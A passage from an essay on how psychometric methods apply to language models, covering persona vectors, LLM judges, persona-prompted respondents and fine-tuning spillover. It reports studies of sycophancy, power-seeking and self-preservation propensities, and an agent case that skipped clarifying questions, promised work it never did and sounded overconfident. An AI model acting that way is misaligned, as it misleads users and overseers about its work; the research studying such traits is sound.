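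A similar limit applies to claims about models in general. If a share q of all models lacks some behaviour, the chance that n randomly chosen models all show it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to .05 gives the largest q consistent with the data at 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is 95 per cent after testing one model and 53 per cent after testing four. Bringing it below 5 per cent takes 59 models, all showing the behaviour.

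Behaviours can be correlated across occasions within a single subject, but these correlations may have the opposite sign to those across models. In humans, for example, someone who types faster than usual makes more mistakes, yet practised typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners.

In the next invented example, three models each answer 100 risky requests under three system prompts. Each cell gives refusals first and warnings second.

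| Model | Lenient prompt | Default prompt | Strict prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 8, 14 | 10, 12 | 12, 10 | 10, 12 |
| E | 18, 24 | 20, 22 | 22, 20 | 20, 22 |
| F | 28, 34 | 30, 32 | 32, 30 | 30, 32 |

Within each model, a stricter prompt turns some warnings into refusals, so the correlation between warnings and refusals is −1. Across the averages of the three models, the correlation is +1, perhaps because developers who train for caution increase both. Pooling all nine pairs gives a correlation of .92, which hides the negative relation within each model. A researcher who studied only F would conclude that refusing and warning are opposites. She might reverse-key the warnings, so that each one lowered a model's caution score.

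Raymond Cattell called the factor analysis of one person over many occasions P-technique. It correlates variables over days or sessions instead of over people, and its factors describe which of that person's states rise and fall together. Applied to F, it would find one dimension with refusals at one end and warnings at the other. Factor analysis of the averages of D, E and F would find one dimension with both at the same end. Both results can be correct, because the first describes how F varies between occasions and the second describes how D, E and F differ from one another.

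Psychologists have mostly worried about the opposite inference, from populations to individuals. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in 2003 that a factor found in differences between people does not by itself describe anything inside one person. Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond nomothetics and idiographics*, cite Peter Molenaar's 2004 paper, among others, for the claim that population results would hold for every individual under ergodicity. This roughly means that everyone follows the same statistical process and that the process stays the same over time. They think psychological phenomena virtually never meet this condition. Repeated runs of one model with fixed weights and settings probably come close, so they are good evidence about that model. They are poor evidence about other models, because different models don't follow the same process.

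Phan and colleagues also point out that a sentence about "people" can refer to everybody, a definable group, most people, some people, or an average person who may not exist. "Language models are cautious" is ambiguous in the same way. A study of A alone supports only the weakest reading, that at least one model is cautious.

### Persona vectors

The best-known traits derived from inside a model are persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). While a language model processes text, it computes several thousand numbers at each of its layers for every word fragment. These numbers are its activations. A persona vector is a direction in this space that goes with a trait such as sycophancy, and researchers obtain it in four steps:

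1. They describe the trait in ordinary language. A frontier language model then writes instructions that call for the trait, instructions that call for its opposite, test questions and a scoring rubric.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both sets of instructions. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows the recipe, uses 20 questions and five versions of each instruction.
3. An LLM judge scores every answer from 0 to 100. *Persona Matters* keeps only answers with at least 50 for the trait and 50 for coherence.
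4. The researchers average the activations over the answers that show the trait, do the same for the opposite answers, and subtract the second average from the first.

The difference is the persona vector. They test it by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes, and check whether the judge's trait score goes up.

This procedure combines two of the four routes. The direction comes from one model, and the meaning of the trait comes largely from the language model that wrote the prompts and rubric. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used similar methods in *The Assistant Axis* to map the characters that a model can play. They developed their list of 275 roles with Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote five system prompts for each role.

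Researchers also use the rubric twice, first to select the answers that define the vector and then to score the steered answers. Suppose only refusals score highly on a rubric for caution. The selected answers will be refusals, the vector will point towards refusing, and steering along it will produce more refusals and higher scores. The test will succeed even if no one has noticed B's warnings or C's questions.

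In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) sorted the sycophantic answers from which they derived their vector into three kinds: validating the user's emotions, skirting a problematic view, and accepting a doubtful premise. Emotional validation was rare at every stage of training, which they attribute partly to their extraction prompts. A vector labelled "sycophancy" may therefore capture little of what many users mean by the word.

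### How people checked the judge

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as their judge and validated it against human ratings, according to Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. Most of the later work has kept the same judge. Lu and colleagues, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, *Persona Matters* and *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) all used it to score or filter answers. If GPT-4.1-mini has an odd idea of some trait, the error will recur in all these studies, and their agreement with one another will look more impressive than it is. (Moskvoretskii and colleagues did repeat their scoring with a second judge, from DeepSeek.)

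Some checks against human judges are much harder than others. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini with three human judges on pairs of answers, one with a trait score above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. Most people can tell a blatantly rude answer from a polite one, but the pairs leave out the middle of the scale, where a half-helpful answer with a warning would probably fall.

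*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a harder test. Four annotators, all colleagues or acquaintances of the authors, labelled 100 answers from ten trait scales, including answers that the judge had placed in the middle or at the wrong end of the scale. They saw neither the judge's score nor the trait the prompt had called for. They recognised a clear trait in 79 per cent of the answers. The judge's filter kept 82 per cent of the answers in which they saw the intended trait and discarded the rest.

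The model wrote most of these texts because it was instructed to, so even perfect agreement between raters about them would not be evidence of how sycophantic it is without instructions.

### Whether the directions carry over

"The vector generalises" can mean that the method for extracting the vector also works in another model, or that a direction extracted from one model works in another. The evidence for the method is stronger, since persona vectors exist in every model family tested in these studies. Chen and colleagues tested models including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. *Persona Vectors in Games* derived its altruism direction from a single Qwen 2.5 model of the same size and presented the work as a case study. Other researchers have since compared several models.

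Lu and colleagues extracted a vector for every role in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, then looked for the main dimensions along which the roles differed in each model. The largest dimension ran from fantastical characters to roles close to the ordinary assistant, and it was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above .92 between every pair. The second largest correlated at .89 between Qwen and Llama but below .61 with Gemma. The third correlated at .56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's was almost unrelated to either. A researcher who studied only Gemma would have found three dimensions without learning that only the first is clearly shared with the other models.

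These dimensions describe how the characters inside one model differ, so they are closer to Cattell's P-technique than to a study of differences between models. Lu and colleagues replicated a within-model structure three times. Whether Gemma, Qwen and Llama differ from each other along the same lines is a separate matter. (Some researchers treat the characters themselves as respondents, which raises problems of its own.)

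The same caution applies to the angles between vectors. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point partly in the same direction, probably because texts about anxious people often mention lapses of attention. This overlap reflects associations that a model has learned, and doesn't predict that models which behave nervously will also be careless.

Sycophancy is the clearest example of a trait whose structure differs between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) extracts one vector for giving in on facts and another for giving in on opinions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. In a Gemma model, the two vectors had a similarity of .84, and either could steer both kinds of sycophancy about equally well. In a Llama model, the similarity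 was −.11, and the opinion vector moved opinion sycophancy over a range of 59 percentage points, compared with only 19 for the factual vector. Researchers would therefore build one sycophancy scale if they started from Gemma but two if they started from Llama.

Zeng and colleagues compared 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if the model already showed it strongly without steering, "steerable" if steering brought it out, and "intractable" if neither held. The classifications were almost identical across the two models for 17 clinician traits, such as empathy and premature reassurance. They differed widely for 19 general traits, of which 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B and only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues call this contrast exploratory because the models differ in family, size and training. They also used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, so it graded its own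 answers.

Visible features of style seem to transfer best between models. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) finds bullet points, formal tone, informal tone and words in capitals among the ten most steerable traits in both of its models. Caution is likely to transfer less well, since it can appear as a refusal in one model and a question in another.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of persistence, although only within a single model lineage. They extracted vectors from OLMo-3-7B after as little as 0.22 per cent of its initial training, and these vectors still steered the finished assistant. Because an early checkpoint and the finished assistant are versions of one model, this is close to testing the same subject again later. Most results held when they repeated the study on Apertus-8B. But most early vectors for "evil"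 had almost no effect on the finished Apertus assistant, and one change in how OLMo-3 expresses sycophancy did not recur.

Moving a direction itself into another model takes an extra step, because two models' activations have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted linear maps between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model on neutral text, then used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Directions that detect a concept kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance. Directions computed as the difference between two averages, as persona vectors are, kept less of their power to steer in 11 of 12 cases, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive under criteria fixed in advance. Truthfulness and sentiment are also simpler than most personality traits.

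*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) provides similar evidence for ten traits, four about animals and six about emotions. Steering a model along its own trait direction made it better at predicting text that expresses the trait. The gain was most reliable when the same model had written the text, and weaker when another model had. Each direction therefore seems to reflect both the trait and the model it came from, and data from one model can't separate the two.

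### A catalogue with one main character

Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, borrows the clinical case report from medicine to describe what he calls behavioural disorders of AI models. He presents 20 cases in five categories and gives most of the cases names, such as Clarification Aversion Syndrome. Eight of the 20 come from one agent, Hazel_OC, which ran on the social platform Moltbook and reported on its own behaviour for about 30 days. These eight include five of the seven cases in the largest category and both cases in the category for context and memory. Jeong gives all eight the lowest of his four grades of evidence.

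Over the 30 days, Hazel_OC counted 312 instructions from its human partner and rated 76 of them as ambiguous. It asked no clarifying questions about those 76 and interpreted 54 per cent of them correctly. After it received an explicit rule about when to ask, none of its work had to be redone during a ten-day trial. Jeong attributes the syndrome to training on human preference ratings, which he thinks penalises showing uncertainty. That is possible, but the problem went away after one rule was added, so the agent's standing instructions may have as much to do with it as its weights.

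Jeong acknowledges that the two context and memory conditions rest entirely on one subject and need replication in several agents. He also suspects that Clarification Aversion, Completion Bias (finishing tasks that the agent should have dropped), Deferral Decay (promising work and not doing it) and Calibration Decay (sounding equally confident whatever the grounds) may be facets of one behavioural profile rather than four separate traits. Only other agents can settle this, because a single agent's habits all occur together and nobody can tell which of them would also occur alone.

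Jeong sees partial confirmation of the largest category in two published cases, both of which concern sycophancy. In one, models agree with wrong medical diagnoses. The other is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for excessive flattery. These cases make it more plausible that preference training causes problems of this general kind, but they aren't evidence that any other agent avoids clarifying questions.

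Jeong also acknowledges that most of the material comes from one model family, Claude, and that a single research group documented all 20 cases. His own experiments show how quickly a generalisation can fail outside one family. Pairs of identical models played a repeated game in which each player either cooperates or betrays the other. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds and two copies of Claude Sonnet in all of them, and Jeong called the tendency "model-general". Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B then also cooperated in every round, but two copies of Llama 3.1 8B both cooperated in only 52.8 per cent. He concluded that cooperation is widespread but not universal. By the earlier formula, even after four models had cooperated, up to about half of all models could still have been exceptions, and somewhat more if the two Claude models count as less than two independent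 subjects.

### When one subject is enough

Jeong defends his use of Hazel_OC by pointing to medicine and psychology, where long observation of one individual is an accepted way to generate hypotheses. The defence is sound for that purpose. Researchers would only think to test whether agents avoid clarifying questions after noticing one that does, and a benchmark that scores only finished tasks would probably never reveal this habit. Jeong also cites AIDS, which doctors first recognised from case reports. However, those reports described a cluster of patients, and doctors suspected a new disease because they saw the same pattern in several people.

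A measure made for one system can also describe that system better than a general measure can. If a bank uses A for customer service and only wants to know how many customers A turns away, the refusal count is more useful than a scale that weights refusals, warnings and questions equally. The bank can also learn from within-subject correlations that a stricter system prompt will replace some warnings with refusals, which no comparison between models would show.

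Even this use is limited, because the system can change. Suppose that after an update, A gives 10 refusals, 5 warnings and 35 clarifying questions. It still acts cautiously 50 times in 100, but its score on the refusal scale falls from 40 to 10. The bank will correctly conclude that A turns away fewer customers, but a safety team that treats the score as a measure of caution will wrongly conclude that A has become less cautious.

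### Before the claim extends to other models

A researcher who wants to turn A's refusal scale into a measure of caution in language models should collect cautious answers from models by different developers before she fixes the scoring rule. At least one other person should write a rubric without seeing hers. If the two rubrics rank the models differently, they probably define caution differently, and more data on the same models won't show which definition is right.

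She should then freeze the rule and apply it to models that played no part in writing it, looking most closely at the low scorers. In about an hour, she could read B's 95 non-refusals and find 40 warnings, whereas reading A's 40 refusals would only confirm what she already believed. Rebuilding the scale from each model in turn also helps. In the opening example, each model comes first on the scale built from its own behaviour, and a ranking that changes with the model used to build the scale can't be a ranking on caution. A larger sample lowers this risk but doesn't remove it. One of Contreras's factors changed when he left out a single developer's models.

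To show that refusals, warnings and questions belong to one trait, she needs to correlate them across models, using each model's average, and keep these correlations separate from those across prompts or runs. If the true correlations are around .40, she needs about 50 independent models, as before. The correlations may also be negative. Among A, B and C, each pair of behaviours correlates at −.50. This means little with only three models, but if the pattern held in fifty, a profile of three scores would describe the models better than a single caution score.

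The equivalent for a persona vector is to repeat the extraction in each new model and compare the results with unsteered behaviour. If vectors for caution work in ten models, all ten can be steered towards caution. To find out whether the ten differ in caution without steering, researchers need answers given under ordinary conditions, scored by people who don't know which model wrote them or what its activations predicted.

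## Prompted or retrained versions of one model used as a sample

Independent language models are scarce, but a researcher can produce a thousand versions of one model in an afternoon. She can put a different character sketch before each question, change the temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's word choice is), or fine-tune copies of the model in different directions. Many studies then treat each version as a respondent. The resulting table has a row for every version and a column for every item, like a table of human answers, so the usual formulas for alpha, correlations and factors can be applied to it.

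What the results describe depends on why the rows differ. The earlier formula for a score needs one more term:

score = μ + b + p + e

μ is still the average over all models, b is this model's distance from that average, and e is chance variation. The new term p is the effect of the persona, prompt or extra training that defines the version. Every row from one model contains the same μ + b, which drops out because correlations use only deviations from the average row. If the model were half a point more agreeable in every version, the correlations would not change. They reflect only the variation the researcher introduced (p) and chance variation (e).

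### Fifty biographies, 1,250 respondents

In the best-known study of this kind, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models a set of personality tests. They told each model to answer to match a short biography, such as that of someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. They combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of wording the answer scale, producing 1,250 simulated respondents per model (50 × 5 × 5). The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

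Each respondent rated 419 statements, including 300 from the IPIP-NEO and 44 from the Big Five Inventory, two questionnaires that measure extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The rest measured related things such as mood, aggression and creativity. The model received each statement separately, so an earlier answer could not influence a later one.

The 1,250 respondents provide much less information than 1,250 people would, because 25 of them share each biography. Two of the biographies describe the same widowed photographer in nearly the same sentences. If the wording of the questions made no difference, the effective sample size would be about 50. For a correlation of .90, that still gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from .83 to .94, so sample size isn't the main weakness of this design.

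The results depended mostly on whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions. In the six base models, which had learned only to continue text, scores for a trait such as extraversion on one questionnaire had almost no correlation with scores for the same trait on the other (the averages ranged from −.01 to .05). In the instruction-tuned models Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, the average was .90. Most instruction-tuned models also had internal consistencies above .90. For discriminant validity, Serapio-García and colleagues required correlations between measures of the same trait to exceed those between different traits by at least .40 on average. Five of the 18 models met this threshold, and two more came within .02 of it.

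Many correlations with the other tests also resembled human ones. For example, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at .74 with its scores for valuing achievement.

Serapio-García and colleagues were more careful about factor analysis, reporting one only as an exploration because they thought their personas did not vary randomly enough for it. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, over 72 per cent of the IPIP-NEO items loaded on the factor they belong to in humans. In Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, the figure was below 45 per cent, although the model had excellent reliability and an average correlation of .80 between the two questionnaires. A model can therefore have good reliability and convergent validity but a factor structure that differs a lot from the human one.

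### Other ways to make the rows differ

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, used a random first answer instead of personas. They tested the Technology Acceptance Model, the theory that people use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. The questionnaire had 13 statements about product recommendations on Amazon, covering usefulness, ease of use and the intention to keep buying there. They collected 500 sets of answers from each of four older models and compared them with those of 248 people.

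Li and colleagues found that changing the temperature or the random seed did little to vary the answers. They therefore picked a statement at random, assigned it a random answer from 1 to 7, and showed both to the model. The model then gave its most probable answer to another randomly chosen statement. They continued this way, showing the model all the earlier answers each time, until all 13 statements had answers.

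Three of the four models met all the criteria for convergent validity. LLaMA-2 failed on purchase intention, with an alpha of .41 and one item loading at .48, below the .50 threshold. All four met the criterion for discriminant validity. The table gives the estimated effects on purchase intention, in standard deviations, and the share of its variance that usefulness and ease of use explain.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-3 | People |
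|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of usefulness | .39 | .46 | .30 | .46 | .22 |
| Effect of ease of use | .11 | .30 | .21 | .19 | .65 |
| Variance explained | 18.4% | 44.3% | 19.7% | 37.3% | 59.9% |

Li and colleagues count this as external validity because every effect is positive and significant, as in the human data. But ease of use has about three times the effect of usefulness in the human data, while usefulness has the larger effect in all four models. A company that used the models to decide what to improve would wrongly prioritize usefulness over ease of use.

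The high consistency may also come from the procedure. If the random first answer to a statement about usefulness is "strongly agree", a model that continues the pattern will agree with the other four statements about usefulness, and if it is "strongly disagree", the model will disagree with them. Across 500 sets, the five items then correlate highly, although the respondents differ only because of a random number and the order of the statements. The correlations do show which statements the model treats as similar. That is relevant to whether language models can reason about psychological constructs, which was part of what Li and colleagues wanted to test, but the correlations don't show whether GPT-4o itself finds recommendations useful.

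In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) changed the trait directly. They used 15 content scales from the MMPI, a clinical inventory of 567 true-or-false statements. For each scale they wrote three descriptions, which point away from the trait, suggest it weakly or suggest it strongly. The strong description for depression describes a character with "no illusions about success". They combined these 45 descriptions with 100 everyday personas to make 4,500 test profiles for each model.

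Vasiliuk and colleagues found that in large instruction-tuned Qwen-2 and LLaMA-3 models, strong descriptions raised the matching score in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, and opposite descriptions lowered it in 95 to 97 per cent. Alpha was around .8 for most of the models they tested, about the same as in humans. They concluded that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models, but noted in their limitations that nobody knows how far a score should move, and that a very large shift might indicate instability.

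### The same model without personas

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*. They gave 365 people and three GPT models the HEXACO-60, which measures six personality traits including honesty-humility, and a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. They collected 401 sets of answers from each model and kept between 387 and 401 after removing invalid ones. They gave the models no personas and varied only the temperature, between 0 and 1.

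The newest model, GPT-4 Turbo, gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out factor analysis. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the dark-trait items shared too little variance to analyse. On the HEXACO-60, a factor model with the expected six traits fitted the human answers only moderately well. For GPT-3.5 it produced impossible correlations between factors, above 1, and for GPT-4 it produced no solution. An exploratory analysis recovered most of the expected traits in people. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, however, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates a low level of the trait, so the items were grouped by wording rather than by trait.

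The data from Peereboom and colleagues can't show that the models lack these traits, a possibility the paper raises, because without personas the formula has no p. That leaves only μ + b, which is constant, and e, which is mostly noise. If a very sociable woman filled in the same questionnaire 400 times in one week, her answers would differ through slips and changes of mood, and a factor analysis of them wouldn't find extraversion even though she is sociable.

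They treated each model as a population, but acknowledge that if a model is more like an individual, nobody can estimate a trait structure from its repeated answers. They add that honesty-humility and the dark traits should still correlate negatively, as these traits did in people (−.33 to −.57). In GPT-3.5 the correlations were about +.41. But a correlation across repeated answers can have the opposite sign to one across subjects, as it did for refusals and warnings in the invented models D, E and F.

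The positive correlation supports their warning about average scores. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage, which on its own would suggest a dangerous model. But the runs that scored higher on cruelty also tended to score higher on honesty and humility, so the averages probably reflect something other than cruelty.

### How a persona can supply the correlation

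GPT-3.5 Turbo appears in both studies. With personas, its scores had excellent reliability and correlated at .84 between two personality questionnaires. Without personas, its scores had no sensible structure. The studies also used different questionnaires, and Peereboom and colleagues presented all the statements in one prompt. A simple calculation shows how much of the difference in results the personas alone could produce.

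Suppose that a persona adds the same amount p to a model's scores on two extraversion questionnaires, and that each score also contains independent noise with a variance of .25. The correlation between the two questionnaires is then

r = var(p) / (var(p) + .25)

| Standard deviation of the personas' effects | Correlation between the questionnaires |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| .5 | .50 |
| 1 | .80 |
| 2 | .94 |

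Every row of this table uses the same model, and only the researcher's choice of personas changes. Convergent validity is excellent with a mixture of recluses and party hosts, modest with fifty similar office workers, and zero with no personas. The problem also exists in human research, where a more varied sample raises correlations, but there the researcher doesn't create the differences between people by writing them into a prompt.

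The 50 biographies used by Serapio-García and colleagues are meant to be generic, and many mention only hobbies and jobs, but others describe personality directly. One person is usually very shy and has trouble getting along with family, another says that people notice how organised she is, and a third has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out. A model that uses this last biography consistently will show high neuroticism, low extraversion and low mood on any questionnaire. The expected correlations between these traits will then appear, because the biography and the tests both reflect ordinary knowledge of what such people are like.

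Serapio-García and colleagues also looked at behaviour, since questionnaires might agree with each other just because they are all questionnaires. They wrote prompts that set one trait at a time to one of nine levels, using 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". Under 2,250 of these prompts, the largest model in each family answered the IPIP-NEO and wrote social media posts. A program that estimates personality from text then scored the posts. The two sets of scores correlated at .67 on average, compared with .38 in human studies.

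The two methods are different, as Campbell and Fiske recommend, but the same prompt controls both. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the prompted level correlated with the questionnaire score at .80 or more. Its correlation with the posts was between .68 and .82. If these correlations were .90 and .75, and the questionnaire and posts had nothing in common except the prompt, their scores would correlate at .90 × .75 = .675. The comparison with the .67 is only approximate, because that figure combines prompts about all five traits. The human correlation of .38 is lower partly because those people were not instructed to be extremely extraverted before they wrote their posts.

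In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an article from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says the method can test how well an evaluation predicts behaviour in the real world. The posts show that the questionnaire predicts how a model will write under the same instruction, but they don't show whether GPT-4o's score without a persona predicts how it treats users. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) cites this work as evidence that language models "inherently simulate personality traits". "Inherently" is too strong for scores that depend on a prompt, and the paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* claims reliability and validity only for some models "under specific prompting configurations".

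### Training one propensity and measuring the others

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) changed models' weights as well as their instructions, and measured behaviour instead of questionnaire answers. They wrote at least 100 test questions and a scoring rubric for each of 24 propensities, including sycophancy, power-seeking, agreeableness and claiming to be sentient. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the answers from 0 to 100.

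They raised one propensity at a time in four ways:

- A system prompt told the model to show the propensity.
- Eight example answers in the prompt showed it.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on 50 such answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded answers to which the judge gave a high score for the propensity.

They also used fine-tuning to lower seven of the propensities. They then scored each version on all 24 propensities and used "spillover" to mean the change in those they had not targeted. Spillover was on average about a quarter as large as the change in the targeted propensity.

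The three starting models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. After excluding versions that had barely moved on their own target, Hunter and colleagues had 89, 75 and 73 versions of these models, respectively. They first subtracted the average spillover for each method. Fine-tuning changed the models whatever the target was. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, tended to move back towards its base model, and without the subtraction this drift could have looked like a trait. They then ran a factor analysis for each starting model, with versions as respondents and the 19 traits closest to concepts from human psychology as variables.

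Three factors accounted for about half of the variance:

| Factor | Traits with the highest loadings, averaged over the three models |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism .86, claiming superintelligence .85, risk affinity .83, power-seeking .81, sycophancy .73 |
| 2 | Agreeableness .88, caring about the user .83, punitiveness −.68, caring about animals .59 |
| 3 | Honesty-humility .92, cooperation .78, rule-based ethics .75 |

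Self-preservation and utilitarian ethics did not belong clearly to any of them.

To find out whether the factors were the same in each model, Hunter and colleagues used Tucker's congruence coefficient,

φ = Σaᵢcᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² · Σcᵢ²)

where aᵢ is the loading of trait i on a factor in one model and cᵢ is its average loading in the other two. A value of 1 means that the loadings have the same pattern. All the values were at least .92. When they shuffled the scores so that any real structure disappeared, 95 per cent of the values fell below .58.

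So the match is very unlikely to be chance. It also extends beyond the two related Qwen models. Nemotron comes from a different developer and is more than ten times as large, and its factors matched the Qwen average at .92 or better.

The match is weaker evidence about the models themselves, because all three saw the same example answers, most of them written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same judge scored the results. If the 50 answers meant to show narcissism also boast of superhuman intelligence, training on them will raise both traits in any model, and the two will load on one factor. Hunter and colleagues removed many overlapping questions but acknowledge that their examples never show one trait alone, and that they can't fully separate the effect of the examples from that of the model. Shuffling the scores doesn't test for this, since it removes the effect of shared examples along with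 everything else.

The effect of shared materials seems to be large. Other models fine-tuned on the same examples predicted the spillover from fine-tuning one model better (a correlation of .71) than the same model did when given system prompts for the same traits (.58). In an earlier experiment, training a Llama model on another model's answers to questions chosen to bring out no particular trait shifted it towards the model that had written them. The shift correlated with the writer's own profile at .90 when Qwen3-8B had written the answers and .71 for GPT-4.1-mini, but only .38 for Nemotron, which was no better than chance.

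The judge is a smaller concern. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, rescored 1,200 answers and agreed well with the first overall (a correlation of .92), though the lowest correlation for a single trait was .69. Human raters only made spot checks.

The number of factors is also uncertain. A standard test that compares the factors with those from random data supported three for the two Qwen models and four for Nemotron. When limited to versions fine-tuned to raise a trait, the test supported one or two, but this left only 14 to 18 versions per model. An earlier round of the project, with a different set of traits, produced six factors, and only one of these reappeared above chance in the model's activations. The full samples are also smaller than they look, because they repeat the same 24 targets with several methods. Adding the seven lowered traits gives at most 31 different targets per model.

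The factors also don't capture asymmetries between traits. Fine-tuning for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by .59 standard units, but fine-tuning for narcissism left honesty-humility almost unchanged (−.08). Cooperation training raised compliance with harmful requests by .84 and lowered agreeableness by .52. Correlations have no direction, so a factor analysis can't show that training for one trait changes another but not the reverse.

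Correlations from human personality research predicted the spillover from fine-tuning only weakly (.32). The spillover was more similar across the three models (.69 on average), so what they share is mostly something other than human personality.

### Manipulation as evidence of validity

A better argument for these designs than their large samples is that they allow a direct test of validity in the causal sense of Borsboom and colleagues. Psychologists can rarely run such a test, because they can't make a person more neurotic for a month and see whether their questionnaire score rises. With a language model, a researcher can change the prompt or the weights and repeat the questionnaire within minutes. If the score rises when she raises the attribute, falls when she lowers it, and stays the same when she changes something else, she has evidence that correlations alone can't provide.

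An experiment like this needs few models. Each model is compared with itself, so b drops out. This is an advantage here because it removes all the other differences between models. Suppose an instruction to be cautious raises the scores of three independent models by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of .5 between models. The 95 per cent interval for the average effect runs from about 1.8 to 4.2 points, so three models are enough to show that the scale responds to the instruction, whereas detecting a correlation of .40 across models requires 47 models.

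Some results meet the stricter requirement that other scores do not change. When Serapio-García and colleagues changed the other four traits in one Flan-PaLM model, its openness score stayed near 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. A tendency to agree with everything would not produce this result. Hunter and colleagues' experiments come close to the test suggested earlier for the careful and careless companies, which was to train one cautious behaviour and see whether the others change too.

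All of this depends on whether the researcher has changed the attribute itself. If 100 actors fill in a depression questionnaire as themselves, and then again while playing a depressed character, nearly all of them will score higher the second time. This shows that the questions describe what people understand by depression and that the actors can tell which answers fit the role, but not that the first set of scores measured how depressed the actors were. A high score under a prompt that describes depression, as in *MindShift*, supports the same limited conclusion, because the model only has to match the statements to the prompt.

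A model's questionnaire answers can follow a prompt even when its other output doesn't. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025), models generally answered questionnaires in line with the personality in their prompt, but some failed to convey the trait when they wrote texts under the same kind of prompt. Agreeableness and neuroticism were particularly difficult. Some models kept to certain levels of these traits even when the prompt called for the opposite, perhaps because developers train assistants to be agreeable and calm. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would have concluded that the prompts had worked.

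Fine-tuning changes a model more than a persona prompt does, because the change remains without any instruction. But it can also teach a style. For example, training on fifty boastful answers may teach a model to use superlatives, which a judge may score as narcissism. Scoring the answers again after an editor has removed the boastful wording would help to distinguish the style from the trait.

### From prompted changes to differences between models

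Even if a manipulation changes the attribute, the scale may still be a poor measure of how unprompted models differ. Suppose a caution score is the sum of a model's caution and its tendency to choose high numbers. An instruction raises every model's caution by 2 points, and every score rises by exactly 2 points, so the scale passes the test perfectly. Across many models without the instruction, however, caution has a standard deviation of .2, and the tendency to choose high numbers varies independently with a standard deviation of .6. Caution then accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in scores (.04 of .40), and the score correlates with caution at only .32.

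This can happen because instructions change a model's scores much more than scores differ between models without those instructions. Flan-PaLM 540B's scores differed by an average of 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, between the lowest and highest prompted levels of a trait. When prompted with only the everyday biographies, the three main Flan-PaLM models had median agreeableness scores of 3.33, 3.67 and 3.89 on the Big Five Inventory, a range of .56. A half-point bias would hardly affect the comparison between prompted levels but could reverse the comparison between models.

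In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk and colleagues ran one analysis of the second kind, comparing models' scores with how they answered two sets of general-knowledge questions. Models that scored higher on the MMPI's defensiveness scale gave longer answers, with correlations of .74 and .81. The reported p-values imply about 11 models, so the 95% confidence interval around .74 runs from roughly .25 to .93. It is also unclear why a long answer would indicate defensiveness. The models with the lowest scores gave only the answer, while the others often added their reasoning, which most users would call helpful.

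If the first factor found by Hunter and colleagues describes how models differ as well as how one model responds to training, then among ordinary assistants that nobody has prompted or retrained, the more sycophantic ones should also seek more power and take more risks. Testing this would require many independent models instead of three, but only one version of each.

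## Questionnaires given to dozens or hundreds of models

Some researchers give the same items, usually a questionnaire, to dozens or hundreds of models and treat each model as one respondent. They don't assign personas, so differences between respondents are differences between models. The results have been discouraging for personality tests. Models differ little in their average scores, and most of that difference comes from how they use the answer scale rather than from the trait. Other studies show that models differ consistently, but in ways that a trait score mostly leaves out.

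### 244 models and 3 per cent of the variance

Zierahn and colleagues first assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories, because many items written for people make little sense for a language model. A statement about enjoying parties, for example, presupposes a body and a social life. Items adapted for language models could reach sufficient content validity, but the original human items did not. They then gave the best inventory to their 244 models from 49 families.

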